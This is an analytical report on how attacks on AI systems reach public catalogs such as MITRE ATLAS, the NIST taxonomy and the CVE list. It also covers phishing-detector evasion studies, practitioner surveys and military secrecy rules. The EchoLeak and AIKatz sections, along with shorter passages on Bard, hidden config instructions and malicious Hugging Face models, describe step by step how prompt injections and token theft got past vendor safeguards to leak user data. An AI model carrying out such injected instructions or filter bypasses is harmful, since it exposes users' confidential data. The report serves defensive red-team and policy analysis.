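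Indirect prompt injection gives a rough idea of how long a new attack takes to reach NIST's taxonomy. In 2023 Kai Greshake of Saarland University demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, using instructions in a web page open in the user's browser to make the chatbot try to draw personal information out of the user. MITRE recorded the case in October 2023. NIST could not have covered the attack before January 2024, and by March 2025 it treated indirect prompt injection as one of the main families of attacks on generative systems. NIST therefore covered the attack at most about 26 months after Greshake's demonstration, and possibly within a year, but at least two months later than MITRE did.

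For older attacks, the delay mainly reflects when NIST started publishing its taxonomy. The current edition covers attacks on security software dating back to 2006, at least 17 years before NIST had a taxonomy to list them in. For someone planning a test today, the age of the current edition matters more. It can't include an attack that researchers first described in the summer of 2025, even if they have studied that attack widely since.

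### Stability and evidence

There are good reasons for a taxonomy to change slowly. Vassilev, the lead author at NIST, has presented the 2025 edition's index as a way to refer precisely to each attack, which helps companies that want to build compliance-checking products and universities designing courses. If the labels changed every month, those companies would have to keep rebuilding their products.

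Changes to MITRE's catalogs can create work for their users. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS's counterpart of that tactic was still a single category in July, so a team that uses both catalogs now has to translate between them. MITRE has also renamed techniques in ATLAS, such as "LLM Plugin Compromise", which became "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025.

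But this argument is about categories, and most late additions to ATLAS are case studies. A new case study can be linked to existing techniques without changing any labels, so MITRE could add case studies every week and revise the techniques twice a year. NIST can't separate examples from categories as easily because its examples are part of the text, but it could still publish lists of new papers under the existing labels between editions.

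The ATLAS records give little support to a second objection, that speed lowers the standard of evidence. All nine case studies that MITRE created within two months of the event have at least one reference, while the five without any took between 265 and 402 days. Some of the references for the fast cases are thin. The record of the poisoned OpenClaw skill, for example, cites only the researcher's own post on X. On the whole, though, waiting has not produced better documentation, and a quick entry can be revised later, as MITRE did with the OpenClaw record in July 2026.

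Adding a technique too quickly is riskier than adding a case study too quickly. A mistake in a case study affects the account of one event, but a technique that MITRE defines hastily from a few demonstrations on one product will appear in the matrix next to methods with years of evidence behind them. The maturity label does little to separate the two, since a technique needs only one demonstration to be labeled Demonstrated.

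### What the faster growth has added

ATLAS has grown quickly. It launched with 30 techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE's *June 2021* (2021). It had 66 techniques in September 2025 and 101 in a copy of the data file dated May 2026 (MITRE, 2026).

Most of the growth is in generative AI. Of the 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in September 2025, 11 have "AI Agent" in their names, and the rest concern language models or the data they draw on. Of the 23 case studies from 2026, 21 involve generative AI. In one of the other two, researchers extracted image-processing models from the Google Photos app. In the other, researchers took over abandoned account names on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so that software requesting a trusted model would download theirs instead. No case study from 2026 describes evasion of an image classifier or any other predictive model.

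Coverage of generative AI has widened. Recent cases include a calendar invitation that let an attacker operate a victim's lights and windows through Gemini, and a backdoor in the template that formats a conversation for a model. This focus is partly deliberate, since Cunningham and Dotter list the expansion into agents and language models among their project's accomplishments. It also reflects which systems companies are now installing. But the 2026 additions offered almost nothing to a team that tests target recognition, regardless of the release schedule.

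Delay can't explain why military cases are missing either. Since the launch, no case has taken much more than three years to enter the file, and MITRE would have had longer than that to record an attack on a military model publicly reported in 2021 or 2022. The one case with a defense victim, the LAMEHUG malware in Ukraine, entered 204 days after a government announced it, close to the median for Incidents since the launch.

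## How a discovered weakness becomes a public record

Most findings pass through at least one other channel before they reach MITRE. Someone who discovers that a chatbot leaks data can write a blog post, tell the vendor, publish a paper, alert a government team or go straight to MITRE, and many people do several of these. The channels differ in who can use them and why people use them, and each leaves something out of the public record.

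| Channel | Who can report | What they gain | Who checks | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company research blog | The company's own staff | Publicity and customers | The company | Customers' names, tests that found nothing |
| Coordinated disclosure, bug bounty | Anyone whose finding fits the vendor's rules | A fix, credit, sometimes money | The vendor, or a firm that sorts its reports | Rejected reports, unless the finder publishes |
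| CVE identifier | Anyone, through a numbering authority | A number that defenders recognize | The numbering authority, often the vendor | Most of the attack steps |
| Academic paper | Researchers | Publication and citations | Peer reviewers, if any | Failed attacks, names of live targets |
| National response team | Victims and partners | Help, and a warning to others | Government analysts | Victims' identities |
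| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a published report to point to | Public attention | The database's editors | Whatever never became public |
| ATLAS submission | Anyone | A place in the catalog | MITRE | Details that don't fit the fields and steps |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | Possible access to other organizations' reports | MITRE | The reporter's identity, and public access |

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and usually holds back the details until there is a fix. A bug bounty adds a payment for reports that meet the vendor's rules. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public number for one software flaw. MITRE runs the CVE list for CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, but numbering authorities issue the identifiers. Many of those authorities are vendors that number flaws in their own products.

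### Blogs, papers and databases

Security companies have a commercial reason to get their work into ATLAS. Trend Micro promoted its case study as "both rare and highly impactful" because MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020. Its researchers had found more than 8,000 exposed registries (stores of packaged software), about 70% of which let strangers upload files. Trend Micro describes the case as based on a real-world data poisoning attack, but MITRE more cautiously classifies it as an Exercise and claims only that an attacker could have tampered with the models in the registries.

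Academic researchers have less to sell, but they also leave things out. The researchers who found 20 flaws in language-model toolkits showed that some of the flaws could be exploited in apps on the public internet. MITRE's summary of their work names all 11 toolkits but none of the apps. Ukraine's response team was also discreet about LAMEHUG's victims, whom the ATLAS record identifies only by sector.

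The AI Incident Database collects what others have already published. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the database had compiled 1,140 incidents in 23 categories of harm and risk, while a mostly automated tracker at the OECD was adding about 330 reports a month. MITRE's records on stolen access to cloud language models and on the deepfake tool ProKYC both link to entries in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors put "alleged" or "allegedly" in the titles of those entries, but MITRE's titles omit the word. Each of MITRE's accounts rests on research by a single security company, and the database entries presumably rest on the same research, so a case that appears in both collections may still have only one source.

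### EchoLeak

EchoLeak let an attacker steal a company's data by sending one email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read the user's email and files. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) traces how the attack got past each of Microsoft's defenses. The email contained instructions for Copilot worded as an ordinary request to the human recipient, so the filter for injected prompts missed them. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed ordinary links from answers, so the attacker had Copilot write the link in a second format that the software didn't catch. The link was also formatted as an image, which the user's program loaded without a click. The program loaded images only from approved sites, so the attacker routed the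 request through an approved Microsoft Teams service.

Researchers at Aim Security reported this weakness to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved a CVE number on April 9, as GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft had a fix ready that month but delayed it after its engineers found more weaknesses in May. Microsoft deployed the final fix to its servers in May, and the details came out on June 11.

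Microsoft itself confirmed the flaw, issued the CVE number, wrote the public description and rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10. NIST, which scores CVE entries separately, gave it 7.5 because its analysts did not count the attack as crossing from one system into another or as altering data. Three days after publication, CISA added its own assessment, which listed no known exploitation. These outside checks are useful, but they came after Microsoft had accepted the report.

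The public description is a single sentence identifying the flaw as a command injection that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. To rebuild the attack, a red team would need Aim's report, which the CVE entry links to, or the paper by Reddy and Gujral of George Washington University, which is based largely on Aim's report.

EchoLeak probably wasn't the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from a production system, although Reddy and Gujral present it that way. In November 2023 the blog Embrace the Red described an attack that made Google's Bard chatbot send out a user's conversation in the address of an image. That attack also got past a similar list of approved sites, by using a Google-owned domain. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak "real-world", but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously, and MITRE accordingly classes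 it as an Exercise. MITRE created the record on June 30, 2026, more than a year after the disclosure. Its references are the academic paper, the CVE entry and an analysis by another security company, but not Aim's own report.

### AIKatz

The second case started with the desktop apps for ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. All three are web pages inside a version of Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Kupchik (2025) explains in *AIKatz* that some of Chromium's processes let other programs read their memory. A program already running on the victim's computer can search that memory for the token that proves the user's identity, then use it to log in as them. Kupchik, who works at Lumia Security, could read and delete conversations this way and insert instructions into them. On ChatGPT and Claude, he could also plant false memories that lasted into later chats.

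Lumia reported the attack to all three vendors, and none accepted it as a vulnerability. Microsoft said that the attacker already has the user's access, so the attack crosses no security boundary and doesn't qualify for a CVE. A screener at HackerOne, the bug-bounty firm, closed the report to Anthropic before it went any further, because the attack needed local access. OpenAI showed some interest at first, then decided that the problem probably lay in the design of Windows and was for Microsoft to solve.

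The vendors have a point, since someone who can run programs as the user can already read the user's files and record keystrokes. Kupchik looked for a version that met Microsoft's standard and found that the Claude app tries to load a missing file belonging to Intel's graphics driver. Anyone able to put a malicious file with that name in the right folder could get another user's Claude app to run it. Intel closed the report as a duplicate of one from December 2023 and gave no date for a fix.

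MITRE accepted AIKatz anyway. Kupchik reports that MITRE added several techniques because of the work, including manipulating a user's chat history. The ATLAS record lists the three vendors' responses, so readers can see that they disagreed, but its summary leaves out the Intel episode.

MITRE created the AIKatz record two days before Kupchik's post appeared, even though every vendor had dismissed the attack. An attack that Microsoft rated as critical took more than a year to reach ATLAS. The most likely explanation for the early AIKatz record is that Lumia took its work to MITRE and helped write it up. For someone choosing what to test, the date of an entry is a poor guide to how serious the attack is, and its presence in ATLAS doesn't mean the vendor agrees there is a flaw.

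### Why model behavior fits badly

The CVE system works well when an AI product fails the way ordinary software does. After somebody put destructive instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0, and users could check which version they had installed. Even prompt injection can sometimes fit this system. Luxembourg's response center, CIRCL, keeps a copy of the records, titled *Common Weakness Enumeration*, with an entry for a prompt injection flaw in the software platform GitLab that could expose private content. The entry lists three ranges of affected versions and credits the person who reported the flaw through HackerOne.

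The EchoLeak entry has a dash in the version field. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers have no version to look up and no patch to install. They have to take the vendor's word that the flaw is gone, and outsiders can often only guess at what changed. After Google fixed the Bard flaw, the list of approved sites was unchanged and Bard could still show images. According to MITRE's record, Google "may" have begun filtering the data in web addresses.

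It's also hard to tell when such a flaw is fixed. A conventional patch corrects a particular piece of code, but blocking one prompt injection leaves the attacker countless other wordings to try. Microsoft first tried to block EchoLeak's routes through the affected apps, and TechSpot attributes the failure of those attempts partly to AI's unpredictability. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. He expects it wherever a system can access private data, takes in malicious text and can send data out. After Microsoft fixed Zenity's attack on a customer-service agent, MITRE noted that the original prompts no longer worked but others might. Assigning a CVE number to each successful wording would produce an endless list, while a single entry for the whole weakness could never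 be closed.

Vendors also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in the configuration files of two coding assistants. GitHub responded by adding a warning about hidden text, while Cursor's maker said the risk was the user's responsibility. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues report in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) that security scanners had left out the weakness behind the Ray hijackings because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature. It already had a CVE number by then, so scanners don't necessarily check for a weakness that has one.

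A working group of the CVE Program has tried to settle when AI flaws should get a CVE number. In October 2025 it brought the CVE Board a draft playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in how programs load model files (CVE Board, 2025). The group stressed that most problems arise in the applications around a model, not in the model itself. This is probably true of reported flaws, but the reporting system also favors flaws in applications. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorts CVE entries from 2021 to 2025, separating adversarial AI from flaws in the AI supply chain, and treats it as an open question whether the list can adequately capture AI weaknesses.

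Evading an image classifier is even further from what the CVE system was made for. Suppose a painted pattern makes a recognition model miss a truck. No line of code is wrong, and retraining may stop that pattern from working while leaving others that work just as well. A defense team that searches the CVE list for ways to test target recognition will mostly find flaws in the software around the model.

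### MITRE's public and private channels

MITRE accepts reports in two ways, but only one, proposing a case study for ATLAS, leads to the public catalog. Anyone can submit a proposal, as Lumia and Trend Micro both did. Cunningham and Dotter credit the latest phase of work with making proposals easier to submit.

The other way is AI Incident Sharing. MITRE was planning protected or anonymized reporting in 2023, and the website opened in September 2024. The site accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks. Anyone can submit one, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for membership in a trusted group that receives anonymized data on other incidents (MITRE, 2024). Organizations share incidents under a data-sharing agreement, and MITRE keeps them in a protected database and can remove identifying details before passing them on (Liaghati and Baker, 2024). The form covers the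 affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim noticed the incident.

This arrangement addresses the main reason companies stay silent about attacks, which is concern for their reputations. Christina Liaghati, who led ATLAS, told IT Brew that organizations could share incidents without that worry, and that MITRE required few fields to make reporting easier (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024). A company that would not publish an embarrassing attack might well report it on these terms.

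But the reports go to the trusted group, and MITRE's launch announcements describe no step that turns a protected report into a public case study. The better this service works, the more MITRE and its members may know that isn't in the catalog, and ATLAS readers can't measure how much is missing.

### Who took part in the Secure AI work

Both the sharing service and much of the recent growth of ATLAS came from a project called Secure AI. MITRE runs it through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research group whose members are mostly companies. Colter and colleagues credit 15 organizations with the first phase, and MITRE's press release two days later adds the Cloud Security Alliance. Sundar (2025) announced a second phase in May 2025, and Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organizations for that one. Ten took part in both:

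| Kind of organization | Both phases | 2024 only | 2025–26 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and finance | Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Standard Chartered | FS-ISAC | Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank |
| Security | AttackIQ, CrowdStrike | BlueRock, Cato Networks, Cloud Security Alliance, HiddenLayer | Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet |
| Technology, telecoms and engineering | Fujitsu, Microsoft, Verizon Business | Intel | Siemens, Sopra Steria |
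| Health care | HCA Healthcare | – | – |
| Defense contracting and consulting | Booz Allen Hamilton | – | – |

Armed services and defense ministries could not have joined the Center as members, because Liaghati and Baker give "non-governmental" as a condition of membership. Booz Allen Hamilton's credited contribution in 2024 was material on membership inference, or working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, so its presence doesn't show that military cases were coming in. Standard Chartered contributed work on removing the safeguards from models that anyone can download, and Verizon pointed to a user of X who keeps publishing ways around chatbots' restrictions. These are sensible concerns for a bank, a telecoms company or a consultancy with many civilian clients.

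MITRE has a military channel outside Secure AI. The 2023 NATO exploratory team led to a research task group in May 2024. According to Liaghati and Baker, the group's aims include sharing intelligence on threats and vulnerabilities and developing red-team exercises. The group's findings do not have to appear in ATLAS.

### Proposals and new rules

Most of these channels depend on people choosing to report. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, proposes combining voluntary reports with a legal duty to report certain incidents promptly. In September 2024 the House science committee approved a milder bill, though that vote alone did not make it law. The bill would have NIST add AI vulnerabilities to its national database and study the need for voluntary incident reporting.

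The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of large AI developers, wrote in May that mechanisms for sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them were still at an early stage. It warned that people often treat these three tasks as one and may build systems that suit none of them. The Forum also has its own information exchange, which covers jailbreaks, data poisoning and other threats to its members' models. As with MITRE's protected database, knowledge can spread among members without becoming a public record.

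According to SecurityBrief, the Cloud Security Alliance has become a CVE numbering authority, at first only for its own tools, and a related foundation is organizing work on flaws in AI agents. CISA wants AI companies to play a larger role in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The program has a pilot for numbering authorities that do frontier AI research, and it tells them not to assign a number to a flaw that matters only in an unsupported installation or one with no real relevance to security.

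Most of the pressure behind these changes comes from flaws that AI *finds* in ordinary software. Infosecurity Magazine cites a forecast of about 70,000 new CVE entries in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the subject in July 2026, and more than 700 people registered. Speakers complained of duplicates, false alarms and long AI-written reports that overworked volunteers had to check. They also described growing queues for CVE numbers and vendors too busy to confirm findings in time. The forum produced no clear agreement on wider changes to the program. The same reviewers now also have to find time for reports of prompt injections and fooled classifiers, which take longer to judge than a faulty line of code.

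## What security logs and practitioner surveys show

Blogs, bug bounties and case studies cover only attacks that somebody decided to make known. Logs and surveys can cover others, because a working system logs what it receives whether or not anyone plans to publish it, and an anonymous questionnaire can reach victims who would never write a blog post. But somebody still has to recognize the attack, which is harder with machine learning than with ordinary hacking.

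### A month of phishing pages

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) investigated whether criminals use the methods that academics write about. Many of those methods need gradients, which show how a model's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly, so an attacker can use them to choose which pixels to alter. The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database and, according to their conference slides (2023), found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). They then asked a security company for data from a phishing detector already in use.

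Phishing pages imitate well-known sites to steal passwords and other data, and this detector used deep learning to recognize the imitations. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe such a detector at a company they call Sigma. It is probably the same company, since two Norton researchers worked on both studies. Sigma's detector compares each page with the genuine sites of the brands it tracks. It passes pages identical to those sites, treats very similar pages as phishing and very different ones as harmless, and queues the rest for human analysts.

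In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of them were simply unlike anything in its training data, and the study's poster (2023) blames most of the detector's failures on "natural" changes that developers couldn't have predicted. The researchers looked at a small subset of the remaining pages. Two of them went through 100 pages and tried to infer what had confused the detector in each. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts:

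| Change to the page | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Obscured "Log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages had more than one change. Anyone with a basic image editor could make these changes, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that such tricks are decades old.

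MITRE ATLAS lists the case as AML.CS0032, an Incident reported by Norton Research Group. In MITRE's account, the detector combines several image classifiers into one phishing score. One classifier checks whether the page looks like a known brand's, and another looks for input forms. Pages with altered logos fooled the first classifier, but other parts of the system still flagged them, which is why MITRE calls the case an "attempted" evasion in its title. MITRE dates it to December 2022, when the paper came out. The pages were from July, so the attack took more than three years to enter the catalog.

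Later papers describe the same 9,000 pages differently. Draganovic and colleagues call them "evasions", and Yuan and colleagues call them false negatives, meaning phishing that the detector missed. Draganovic and colleagues also write that users saw the pages in the study's own sample, which Sigma collected in late 2022. That is hard to reconcile with MITRE's account, unless the other components flagged pages without blocking them in time. Whether or not users saw them, the 9,000 are pages that the detector was unsure about, and most were probably not attempts to fool a model.

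### Why simple tricks may be enough

The study's two other cases suggest why criminals might not use gradients. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block high-volume attacks, including repeated probing. The verdict is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may never learn which change worked.

The other case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings the contestants couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Researchers often judge an attack by how many queries it needs, but a criminal may care more about how long it takes.

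The poster also quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the expense lies in building a tool that can produce many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than in computing a deceptive input.

Academic papers seldom report how much money or time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. A red team can therefore use the NIST taxonomy, which draws on this kind of research, to find possible attacks but not to tell which ones take little money or time.

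### What the analysts' queue leaves out

The study is good evidence that low-effort changes can confuse a commercial detector. It is much weaker evidence that attackers don't compute gradients, because the sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, and the most successful evasions are the least likely to be among them. Suppose a detector blocks pages that score above 90, passes those below 30 and queues the rest. A page whose score an attacker lowers from 95 to 60 will be in the sample, but one lowered to 20 won't, because the detector will have passed it as harmless.

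The researchers also judged the pages by eye, so they could have missed some altered logos. Draganovic and colleagues cite an experiment that fooled logo detectors with changes too small for people to see.

Researchers can also mistake an accidental flaw for deliberate evasion. A logo may be blurry because the criminal wanted to fool a classifier or because he copied a bad image, and Yuan and colleagues point out that only the attacker could confirm which. They also had no access to the detector, so they couldn't check whether the visible change had caused its error. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides about whether real attackers compute gradients.

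Tests on users don't resolve the question of intent. Yuan and colleagues showed 470 Americans screenshots of genuine and fake pages after telling them the study was about phishing. Participants spotted the phishing pages from the July sample more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The criminals may have been careless, or they may have accepted losing some victims to get past the software. But when Draganovic and colleagues tested 126 people without mentioning phishing, the best-made pages of this kind deceived most of them, including IT experts.

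### Later logs and scans

A larger study has since confirmed that simple changes work. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) covers more than 450,000 real phishing sites and six detection systems. A manual review of 6,000 failures found that removing the logo is enough to defeat a detector that relies on logos. However, the researchers tested the models on pages they had collected, so the study doesn't show what a company's deployed system caught or missed.

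The claim about gradients has also spread to other kinds of software. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection systems, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. The paper also argues, reasonably, that outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and usually can't query it. But the citation adds no new logs, and the July sample consisted of web pages, not network traffic.

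More recent scans and logs are better at finding malicious code and stolen accounts. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a method that runs models and monitors their requests to the operating system, such as opening files or connecting to other machines. The method found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face. Some such models would get past a scanner that only reads the file. In one ATLAS Incident, attackers had apparently damaged their model files on purpose so that the malicious code would run before the files failed to load. Hugging Face's scanner didn't flag these files.

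Several other ATLAS Incidents came to light through traces that any intrusion might leave. Sysdig used Amazon's activity logs to study how thieves were exploiting stolen access to language models. Microsoft's investigators traced malicious processes on a system and found the spies who used an OpenAI programming interface. The spies had occupied that system for months. Neither method would reveal that a classifier had given a wrong answer. Monitoring system calls wouldn't reveal a backdoor that only changes a model's predictions either, because the system calls would look normal.

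### What practitioners reported

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) is the interview study behind Microsoft's figure of 25 unprepared businesses out of 28. It asked how well organizations could protect their models, detect attacks and respond to them. It didn't measure how often attacks happen, and interviewees couldn't report attacks their organizations had failed to detect. Microsoft also had an interest in the answer because it sells security products. According to Yuan and colleagues, only five of the 28 organizations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

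For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked about attacks directly in an anonymous online survey of 32 questions. The 139 respondents included machine-learning engineers, data scientists and researchers. The team recruited through its own contacts, social media and online groups, and did not pay participants. One of the groups was for users of a toolkit for testing models against attacks, which may have brought in people with a special interest in the subject. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had no experience of the topic or found it irrelevant to their work, and one declined for confidentiality reasons. There was no fixed list of invited people, so the survey has no meaningful response rate.

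The survey asked whether respondents had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes, eight of them more than four times. That looks like a high rate of attack until one reads their descriptions:

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach, apparently unrelated to the model | 6 |
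| Another ordinary security problem, such as a botnet | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five of the 139 people (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning. Two of the five wrote about image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Without those two, the figure is 2.2%. Of the other three, one said that users spam a system to improve their job searches, and another wrote vaguely of systems "retrained to provide false outputs". The third described sabotage by a partner company's employees, who stalled or spoiled the labeling of training data because they felt threatened by automation.

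The count might have been higher with different questions. Respondents later saw descriptions of particular attacks and were asked how relevant each one was. One mentioned users who tested different comments to see what would trigger a spam model, then shared what they learned. Another had seen poisoning and evasion in a penetration test. Up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the figures. They named five sectors, the largest being health care and IT security, and did not list defense.

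Grosse and colleagues say their survey gives the first published estimate of real incidents that the media hadn't covered. But they don't mention asking whether victims told a vendor, a government team or anyone else, so the survey can't show what share of attacks goes unreported.

All these answers are from before the release of ChatGPT. Researchers have since questioned practitioners again for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) and *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), and the 2022 figures shouldn't be read as current rates. For a team that tests target recognition, the older answers have an advantage because more than half the respondents used supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. Their systems were therefore closer to a target classifier than most of what ATLAS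 now records.

### Attacks that look like mistakes

Both logs and surveys are subject to *detection bias*. Some attacks are easier to notice than others, so the ones that get noticed aren't typical. A hacker often leaves a strange login or an unknown program, but a successful evasion may leave only a prediction. For example, when a detector rates a phishing page as harmless, nothing crashes, and the prediction is the same one it gives to pages that really are harmless.

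Poisoning is hard to diagnose for a different reason. A model with a backdoor can pass every routine test that doesn't include the planted pattern. Cruder poisoning makes the model worse overall, but so do many problems that no attacker caused. One of Grosse and colleagues' respondents described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a very common family of malware distorted a model until it did worse than the previous version, and blamed a badly configured filter. The distortion resembled the VirusTotal ransomware case in ATLAS, and a company that saw only the damage to its model might not be able to tell the two apart.

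People also expect models to make errors, so they can explain almost any wrong output without suspecting an attack. In the survey, six people who considered evasion relevant didn't see it as a security issue, and one suggested that it "may be a case of overfitting", a common training flaw. The survey also found no clear sign that knowing about these attacks helps people recognize them. The 40 respondents who claimed such knowledge didn't report significantly more circumventions than the other 99, but with only 24 positive answers, the test could easily have missed a difference.

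People who receive phishing emails can report the ones that security software misses. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. They could study these messages only because recipients had reported them, and a sample of what the software had flagged would have contained none of them. A target-recognition system has no such recipients to report its errors, since if it misses a painted truck, probably only the truck's crew know.

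### Agreement and conflict with the case studies

Logs, surveys and ATLAS Incidents all show that real attackers often use simple methods. Tay's abusers typed insults, the California fraudster wore a wig, and no one in the survey described anything more technical. The same sources show that ordinary security problems are at least as common as attacks on models. Ten of the 15 survey answers clear enough to classify apparently described ordinary breaches or intrusions, and only about half of the ATLAS Incidents involve adversarial machine learning.

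Some of the Exercises, such as MITRE's printed patch against face identification, need more skill. But this difference has shrunk as the catalog has added more prompt injections, many of which are just well-chosen sentences. The phishing case also supports Raff and colleagues' advice to rely on the system around a model, if MITRE is right that the other components flagged the pages. A red team that followed this evidence would first try changes that take little effort and judge the result by what the whole system did.

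The sources differ most in their counts. One detector sent thousands of doubtful pages to analysts in a single month, and ATLAS lists all of that activity as one case study. Other case studies cover a single event, so the number of case studies is a poor measure of how often a type of attack happens. The survey also found sabotage by people who had been assigned to label the data. The poisoning Incidents include no attackers of this kind, since it was outsiders who poisoned Tay and flooded VirusTotal.

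MITRE also presents the phishing case with more certainty than the evidence supports. Two researchers only inferred the technique from screenshots, but MITRE calls the pages adversarial examples and files the case as an Incident, a type of record that can support the label Realized.

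## Why military incidents stay out of public records

A company that finds altered phishing pages in its logs can publish them if it wants to, but an armed force that finds an altered truck in a drone's video must first satisfy several layers of secrecy rules. The rules described here are mostly American because both catalogs are American.

In an invented example, a US Army unit flies a small reconnaissance drone that recognizes targets automatically, using a model a contractor trained. For months the model labels the enemy's supply trucks correctly. Then the enemy drapes the trucks in printed netting, and the model stops detecting them. An analyst watching the video notices the trucks, compares old and new footage, and concludes that the netting caused the failure. ATLAS would class this as an Incident because a real attacker did it, and it would be the catalog's first Incident to target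 a military model.

### Classifying the report

The basic classification rules are in the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), better known as Executive Order 13526. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that oversees government secrecy, applied it in *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (2026).

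Information must meet four conditions to be classified. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own, produce or control the information. It must fall into one of eight categories. The official must expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

The netting report would easily meet these conditions. Soldiers wrote it, and it fits two of the categories, "military plans, weapons systems, or operations" and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security. The official could also easily describe the damage, since the enemy would learn that the netting works. If the official expected "serious" damage, the report would be classified Secret, the middle of the three levels.

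The order also says that officials in significant doubt shouldn't classify information, and that they may not classify it to hide an error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The Army couldn't lawfully keep the netting secret to hide poor testing of the model. But this ban concerns the official's purpose, and the same fact can both embarrass the Army and help the enemy. An outsider who can't read the report can't tell which reason led to its classification. People with access can challenge the decision, and the order forbids retribution against them.

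In practice, the analyst would probably never weigh any of this. Agencies write *classification guides*, which list the kinds of information in a program and give the classification level and duration for each. If the drone's guide classifies specific weaknesses of the model as Secret, the analyst just copies the marking. Someone who had never heard of the netting made the decision earlier, so nobody has to ask whether this incident would be worth publishing.

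The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers a review of nine classification guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Eight fell short of the requirements. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much to the reader's judgment, and two didn't give a classification level for each item. The sample is small and includes no guides from the armed services. Still, vague guides probably lead cautious people to classify more than they need to.

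### Classifying a collection of public facts

The contractor might try to write a case study from unclassified material only. Suppose a press release names the drone, a conference paper describes its model, a bystander has posted a photo of the netted trucks, and the Army has announced a software update. None of these facts alone reveals that the netting fooled the model. But under the White House order, officials can classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals a sensitive connection that the separate facts don't.

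An ATLAS case study is a compilation of this kind. It links a target, a date and an attacker to a series of steps, and those links make it useful to a red team. The contractor might therefore be unable to publish a record even if every sentence in it is unclassified.

The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it wouldn't cover the same facts if a journalist put them together without government help. MITRE could in principle build a record from the journalist's article. But a leak doesn't declassify anything, so an official who knew the facts still couldn't confirm them, and neither could anyone at MITRE who had learned them through government work.

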